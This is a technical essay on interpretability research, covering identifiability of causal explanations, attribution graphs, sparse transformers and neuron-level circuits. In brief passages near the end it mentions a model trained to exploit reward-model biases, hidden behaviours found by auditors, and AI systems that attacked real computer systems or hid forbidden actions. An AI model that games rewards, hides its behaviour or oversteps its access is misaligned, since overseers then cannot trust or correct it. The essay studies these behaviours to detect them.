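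Joshi and colleagues' claim is much stronger for counterfactuals about concepts. One such counterfactual is that a model would have complied with a request if it had not judged the request harmful. Suppose two directions in the model's activations both separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Moving the activations along the first direction turns the refusal into compliance, and moving them along the second changes nothing. Both results are certain, but the counterfactual is true if the first direction is the judgement and false if the second is. More runs won't show which direction is the judgement unless the researcher has said what else a judgement of harm should do, for instance that it should affect how the model describes the request.

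The claim also holds in some other cases. A counterfactual about training, such as whether the model would have refused if its developers had left out certain documents, could require retraining it. People who can use a model only through a company's website can't overwrite its activations, so they can't test even counterfactuals about its components.

### Learning the variables from data

Causal representation learning tries to infer the right variables instead of leaving the choice to people. Work in this field usually assumes that a few meaningful variables generated the data through an unknown process, and studies what further assumptions would make it possible to recover them. Without further assumptions, they can't be recovered, because if one set of coordinates reproduces the data, so does any reversible mixture of them. A coordinate that represents speech in one solution may combine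 speech and music in another.

Varied data can remove some of this freedom. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown ways. The method can separate sentiment from topic if sentiment sometimes changes while the topic stays the same, but it recovers only their combination if the two always change together in the data.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) applies causal discovery to the network itself. In most work on causal abstraction, a person proposes an algorithm and tests it, which is impossible when nobody knows how the task could be done. The paper's method instead learns a small high-level model from neuron activity. It assumes that neurons influence one another through a few hidden factors, each of which summarises some neurons and passes the summary to others.

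The crucial condition is what they call the anchor assumption. Each factor must have at least one neuron that feeds only that factor, and at least one neuron that only that factor feeds. Take six neurons and two factors. Neurons 1 and 2 feed the first factor, which feeds neurons 4 and 5. Neurons 2 and 3 feed the second factor, which feeds neurons 5 and 6. Someone who sees only the neurons would observe the following:

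| Neuron | Neurons it influences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 5 and 6 |

Neurons 1 and 3 are anchors, so each one's list of targets is exactly the list for one factor. Neuron 2's list contains both of these lists, which shows that it feeds both factors. The researcher doesn't need to know in advance which neurons are anchors, because anchors are the ones whose lists contain no shorter list.

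Saulus and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the connections between neurons and factors are unique apart from the numbering of the factors. But in general, one can relabel the factors' values in any reversible way without changing the neurons' behaviour. If each factor is a weighted sum of the neurons that feed it, only its scale and zero point are undetermined.

The method was tested on artificial systems with known factors. In the 13 settings where theory predicted recovery up to scale and starting point, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Perfect recovery would give 1, but correlations of around 0.6 to 0.7 were common even after the true factors had been deliberately mixed together, so 0.83 is weaker evidence of recovery than it looks. Results also varied considerably between systems.

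They then trained five small networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, to decide whether a number below a million is divisible by 6. A person would check divisibility by 2 and by 3. The method learned three factors from the networks' activations, without being told about either check. One of the factors had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. Divisibility by 3 was much harder to find. It scored 0.32 on a measure that allows for nonlinear relationships, though irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14. The low score might mean that the method missed the concept, or that the networks had found another way to solve the problem.

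This is identification in the full technical sense, because a theorem guarantees a unique answer under its assumptions. But those assumptions don't fit a neural network well. In an ordinary network of this type, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. If the graph came straight from the code, all the neurons in a layer would have the same targets, and there would be only one factor between each pair of layers. To find more factors, the method has to learn a sparser graph from data by ignoring weak connections. Its theory then requires the causal faithfulness assumption again, and its statistical model adds random noise that the network doesn't have.

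The researcher also has to supply the number of factors. Saulus and colleagues haven't yet tested whether changing a factor in a trained network affects the output as the high-level model predicts. That experiment can be run on any network, and it would be better evidence than a factor's correlation with a concept that people happened to think of.

### Restricting the maps

The simplest reply to Sutter and colleagues is to forbid maps that can do the computation themselves. The obvious choice is to allow only linear maps, and the network's architecture gives a reason to favour them. Attention heads and MLPs read the residual stream largely through weighted sums, so a later component can use a linearly stored variable directly. If extracting a variable takes an eight-layer network that the model doesn't contain, there is less reason to think the model uses that variable.

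The evidence for linearity is decent but incomplete. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable nonlinearly. But researchers have found clear nonlinear storage in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, and an analysis limited to linear maps would miss it. The paper ties the question of linearity to the broader question of which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm.

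Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. In their largest IOI model, linear maps tracked the model's abilities more closely than nonlinear ones did. They found this suggestive but couldn't turn it into an argument for linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so even linear maps may add something the model lacks.

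Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations, raised a similar problem. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers debated for years how powerful a probe should be. They proposed several remedies but never agreed on a limit. One remedy was to subtract the probe's score on random labels, and another was to penalise the probe for the length of its description. Both have counterparts for alignment maps, and both amount to adding a term to the objective.

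Many algorithms fail to match the network when the map must be linear, so a match is evidence about the network and not only about the map. But restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In the digit example, three orders of addition matched under linear maps.

### Judging an explanation by its use

Another reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Joshi and colleagues attribute this view to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would advance some larger goal, and judge their methods by the results. On this view, an explanation that lets someone predict when a model will fail is good enough, even if a rival explanation would have worked equally well.

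Joshi and colleagues answer that this implicitly reintroduces identification, because success on a test task is encouraging only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. They cite classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features and worked on familiar data but failed when the data changed. The training data had not determined which features would carry over.

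They are right that a narrow test can mislead, but their answer does not require a unique explanation. Researchers need only exclude rival explanations that would differ in cases relevant to their goal, so two explanations that agree on all of those cases can both remain. Joshi and colleagues come close to saying this themselves when they propose that different uses need different amounts of identification. Finding the group of coordinates that contains a concept may be enough to steer a model, while editing a single fact requires finding the individual coordinate.

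Lin and Liu make a similar allowance. Their rules apply only to papers that make causal claims, so an engineer who reports that a change made a model safer on certain tests doesn't need to identify a mechanism. Without identifying one, though, the engineer has to test the change elsewhere to be confident that it will work there.

### Classical identification or another objective?

In the school example, the two accounts of breakfast implied different results if every pupil ate it, and nobody could tell from the records which account was false. But when two high-level explanations of a network disagree about the effect of changing some activations, a researcher can make the change and check the result.

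Each map in Sutter and colleagues' theorem yields a true statement about how the network responds when someone alters its activations in a peculiar way, so the theorem doesn't even produce a disagreement of that kind. But such statements are available for every algorithm, so people learn nothing from them. Ruling them out means deciding which maps, inputs and interventions are acceptable. These decisions extend the objective, just as choosing between zeros and averages for an ablation does.

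Some defenders of identification describe their own assumptions in similar terms. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the "true" variables in causal representation learning need not exist, and that the assumption that they do can be treated as a "mathematical specification of what makes features interesting". On that reading, an identification theorem shows that a particular specification has only one solution. This is useful to anyone running a search, because it means that two successful searches will agree.

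The classical problem does return for claims that connect activations to something outside the network. Suppose that in all the available examples, the honest answers are also the formal ones. A direction that separates honest from dishonest answers then separates formal from informal ones equally well, and the examples can't show which label is right. Adding honest answers in casual language would resolve this, and they are easy to write. It is much harder to find out whether a direction tracks what a model believes or only what people would say, because the two differ when the model knows something that people don't, and nobody knows how to label those cases.

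## Case studies in making circuits readable

A correct circuit with correct labels can still be too large for anyone to follow. For the Greater-Than task, a perfect search algorithm would return the circuit's 262 edges, but not the short summary that explains them.

### Error plus length

Making a circuit readable is also an optimization problem. Among the possible explanations E of a behaviour, one wants the E that minimises

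error(E) + λ · length(E).

The error is the gap between what E predicts and what the network does. The length is the number of bits needed to write E in a language the reader knows. λ sets how much accuracy the reader will give up to shorten E by one bit.

Most circuit searches penalise the number of edges, which is a poor measure of how long a circuit's description needs to be. "Every attention head in the first six layers of GPT-2 Small feeds every MLP in the last six" describes 432 edges in one sentence. In contrast, the three-edge IOI circuit that Chen and colleagues found runs through MLP 0, which has about 4.7 million weights, and listing the edges doesn't explain what any of those weights do.

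Picking out 262 edges from 32,923 takes about 2,200 bits, or 275 characters of plain text, so a list of edges is about as long as a summary in words. The summary is easier to understand because readers already know what "start year" means, whereas they learn little from "head 9.1 feeds MLP 10" until someone works out what the head sends. The length of a description therefore depends on its vocabulary, and much of the work of making circuits readable is finding a better vocabulary.

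### From a prompt to a diagram

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a way to make circuits readable for one prompt at a time. In one example, an 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

The researchers first built a vocabulary by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using only a few features at a time. "Cross-layer" means each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times a penalty on active features, so it already trades accuracy against length. The largest transcoder for this model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token.

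Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, whose most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the test set included only ones that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed terms and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws from each token. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but this is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Freezing these parts makes the interactions between features linear. The strength of each edge between two features is the activation of the feature it starts from times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. The result, which they call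 an attribution graph, can have millions of edges even for a short prompt.

The next step is pruning. The researchers convert the strengths of each node's incoming edges into positive shares that add up to 1, and put these shares in a matrix A. The influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is then

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They give figures for a similar prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA":

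| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from error terms or deleted nodes. If we treat the missing completeness as the error and the number of nodes as the length, a penalty of 0.001 per node favours the 137-node graph, 0.002 the 55-node graph, and 0.005 the 27-node graph. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand.

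A completeness of 0.70 doesn't mean that the graph would reproduce 70% of the model's behaviour. In the earlier example, where the output is C + A − B, setting C = 2 and A = B = 1 gives an output of 2. Because influence ignores signs, C's share is one half, and A and B have a quarter each. The 80% rule keeps C and one of the other two, so the output of the pruned graph is either 3 or 1.

Fifty-five nodes are still a lot to take in, so the researchers group them by hand. For instance, three features are active on "Digital" in the first prompt. They respond to different spellings and contexts, but all that matters here is that the word starts with D, so the researchers combine them into one box. The finished diagram has three main paths, one for each word of the acronym. Each runs from the word to features that promote its first letter in the right position, and then to features that promote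 "DAG".

The researchers tried to automate the grouping by clustering similar features, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Most people read the finished diagrams, but these are the only stage whose accuracy nobody measured. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features in addition problems that indicate only that the prompt is about maths.

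Simplifying can also hide part of a mechanism. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But the single-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model works, even though it is more readable.

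### Testing the diagram

Ameisen and colleagues tested the acronym diagram on the original model by reversing the sign of every feature in a group. Reversing either the "Digital" group or the "Analytics" group weakened the features for "DA", as expected from the diagram.

Some of this agreement is automatic, because an edge measures a direct effect that the intervention then reproduces. Indirect effects further along a path are more informative. The researchers also chose the range of layers where each intervention had the largest effect, and some groups needed a much stronger intervention before the output changed noticeably. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. The replacement model's predictions became much less accurate many layers after an intervention.

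*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a more convincing test, which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't explain. But the graph also contains direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

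Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A common obstacle was that the graphs took attention patterns as given. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the position of the correct option, but didn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

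### Training a network to be readable

Another approach is to simplify the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so each neuron had few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

They then pruned the models to find circuits for simple coding tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the matching single or double quotation mark. In this circuit, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes between the two kinds. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it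 determines the closing mark. A reader can follow these steps without a separate network to define the features.

Sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also reported early attempts to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. Without a link between the two, researchers may learn little from a sparse model's circuit about the models people use, which could solve the same task differently.

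### Returning to neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because neurons seemed unreadable. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the readability of neurons in a small language model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

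The estimate depends on what counts as one job and on whether to include weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata argues that such mixtures usually grow out of related ideas during training, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". A reader could learn these related responses more easily than an arbitrary list.

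Looking at what a neuron contributes to the output can also simplify its description. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, and an automated description of them didn't mention the name. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

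Ameisen and colleagues, however, found that neurons did substantially worse than transcoder features on all their measures, even after they discarded weak activations. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, combinations of neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than individual neurons did. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion in early image networks to their architecture, so the AlexNet result may not apply to newer models. Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, take a middle position by assigning concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation. Changing only the relevant range did less damage to other abilities than disabling the whole neuron.

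Readable neurons are useful for circuits only if a reader doesn't need too many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studies a language model that uses only some of its neurons on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this still leaves 320 neurons per layer on each token, or 3,200 neuron activations per layer for a ten-token prompt.

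inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. For a reader, the number matters more than the share. These figures cover everything the model does on ordinary text, though, and a single behaviour can require far fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons were enough to control one behaviour, and also traces the same kind of city–state–capital reasoning as the Dallas example.

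Using neurons avoids one source of error because they belong to the original model, so there is no replacement that might work differently. But it doesn't make a circuit unique, as Yavuz showed with alternative groups of neurons for the Lion King question.

### Labelling and grouping

Someone still has to say what each neuron or feature does, and people make mistakes even in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such problems, so they could plot each feature's response to all of them. The plots showed that they had mislabelled some features when they relied on examples of text. For instance, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can list every input for a concept like refusal, so similar mistakes would be harder to catch.

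Individual features can also be too specific. When the researchers wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during", no feature was active on all of them, even though many features seemed to mean "say 'during'". The features in larger transcoders were even more specialised. A larger transcoder therefore reduces the error but leaves more features to group.

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* proposes a way to automate the grouping. The work began with several days of printing out activations and annotating them by hand. The automated method selects nodes from an attribution graph and measures how they respond to related prompts that vary the context. Features that respond in similar ways can then go in the same group. This uses behaviour to decide which differences matter, but the result still depends on which prompts someone tries.

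Automated labelling has improved considerably. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human labels more reliable. By November 2026, Tigges and colleagues were using AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions. The agents could also use these descriptions to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

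### Does an explanation help anyone predict?

A readable explanation should let someone make predictions they couldn't make without it. Tigges and colleagues gave an AI judge a neuron's description, and the judge distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the simulation could have repaired.

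Telling relevant text from random text is fairly easy, and the results may be less impressive on unusual inputs. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an original aim of interpretability was to anticipate problems before anyone had seen them. A description that works on ordinary text could still miss what a neuron does in the rare situation that matters.

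These tests also concern single neurons, and a reader who understands every neuron might still not understand how they work together. The rank correlation of 0.72 is closer to a test of a circuit, because it compares the graph's connections with the effects of interventions. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. In both cases, though, the prediction comes from numbers in the graph, not from a reader who has studied the diagram.

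A direct test of readers could give some people or AI systems a circuit and ask them to predict what the model will do after an intervention or on a new prompt. Others would make the same predictions with only the original prompt, or with an equally large graph whose connections have been shuffled. These controls are necessary because readers may guess correctly from general knowledge. For example, anyone who knows that Sacramento is the capital of California might guess the outcome of the Texas swap without looking at the graph.

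The addition example suggests a more demanding question, which is what the model will answer when particular features are suppressed. For 36 + 59, the diagram has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed those for a second number ending in 9, it answered 91. A reader of the diagram could have predicted that only the last digit would change, but probably not which digit would replace the 5.

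Some work tests whether explanations help with a practical task. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, which usually worked better than searching for keywords but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such comparisons show whether a tool is worth using, but a tool can help find a behaviour without fully explaining how the model produces it.

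### What chosen examples can show

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs and acknowledge that the sample is biased. The Dallas experiment is enough on its own to show that a model can use an intermediate step it never writes down, but it doesn't show how often the model does this. In another case study, they found that the model chose rhyming words before it began a line of poetry, but they found features for such plans in only about half the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model might not have planned, or the transcoder might lack features for the planned words.

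The same ambiguity applies to the three quarters of prompts for which the method gave no satisfying insight. The method fails more often when the important computation happens in attention or when the transcoder reconstructs the activations badly, so the readable mechanisms probably differ systematically from the others and aren't a fair guide to them. More case studies with the same tool wouldn't correct this bias.

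Choosing examples after seeing which ones work is less of a problem if the researchers then test them fairly. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, so they couldn't redraw a diagram to fit the results. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, which makes it less likely that the graphs work only for one team.

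A single case can reveal something that the model's output would not. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the trained model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Lindsey and colleagues found that features representing the reward model's biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Most of the support came from ordinary cooking features that had acquired a direct link to chocolate. Yet reversing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". The graph showed both routes, but a reader who judged their importance by the strength of the edges could have wrongly expected the reversal to have little effect.

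### When the reader is an AI system

An AI system can read a graph with thousands of nodes, so the graph doesn't have to be reduced to 55 nodes or a dozen boxes. The system can use a smaller λ in the formula and accept a longer explanation with less error. It can also keep the raw graph, try several groupings and run an intervention whenever a label is in doubt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it may eventually be enough for features to be readable by AI, and Cammarata wants AI agents to test explanations on a large scale.

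This would remove much of the labour, but people would still need short explanations, because a company, a court or a regulator can't act on a graph that only another AI system can interpret. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term focus on fully decomposing models to nearer-term safety work, including investigating why AI systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey lists "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" among the needs.

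People who rely on an AI reader also need to check its summary, but they can do this without reading the whole graph. If the summary claims that a model reached "Austin" through features for Texas, they can ask for an intervention that could disprove the claim and run it on the original model. An AI reader could therefore do most of the searching and compressing while people check a few short, testable claims. Those checks would catch a false claim about a mechanism more easily than the omission of an important mechanism.
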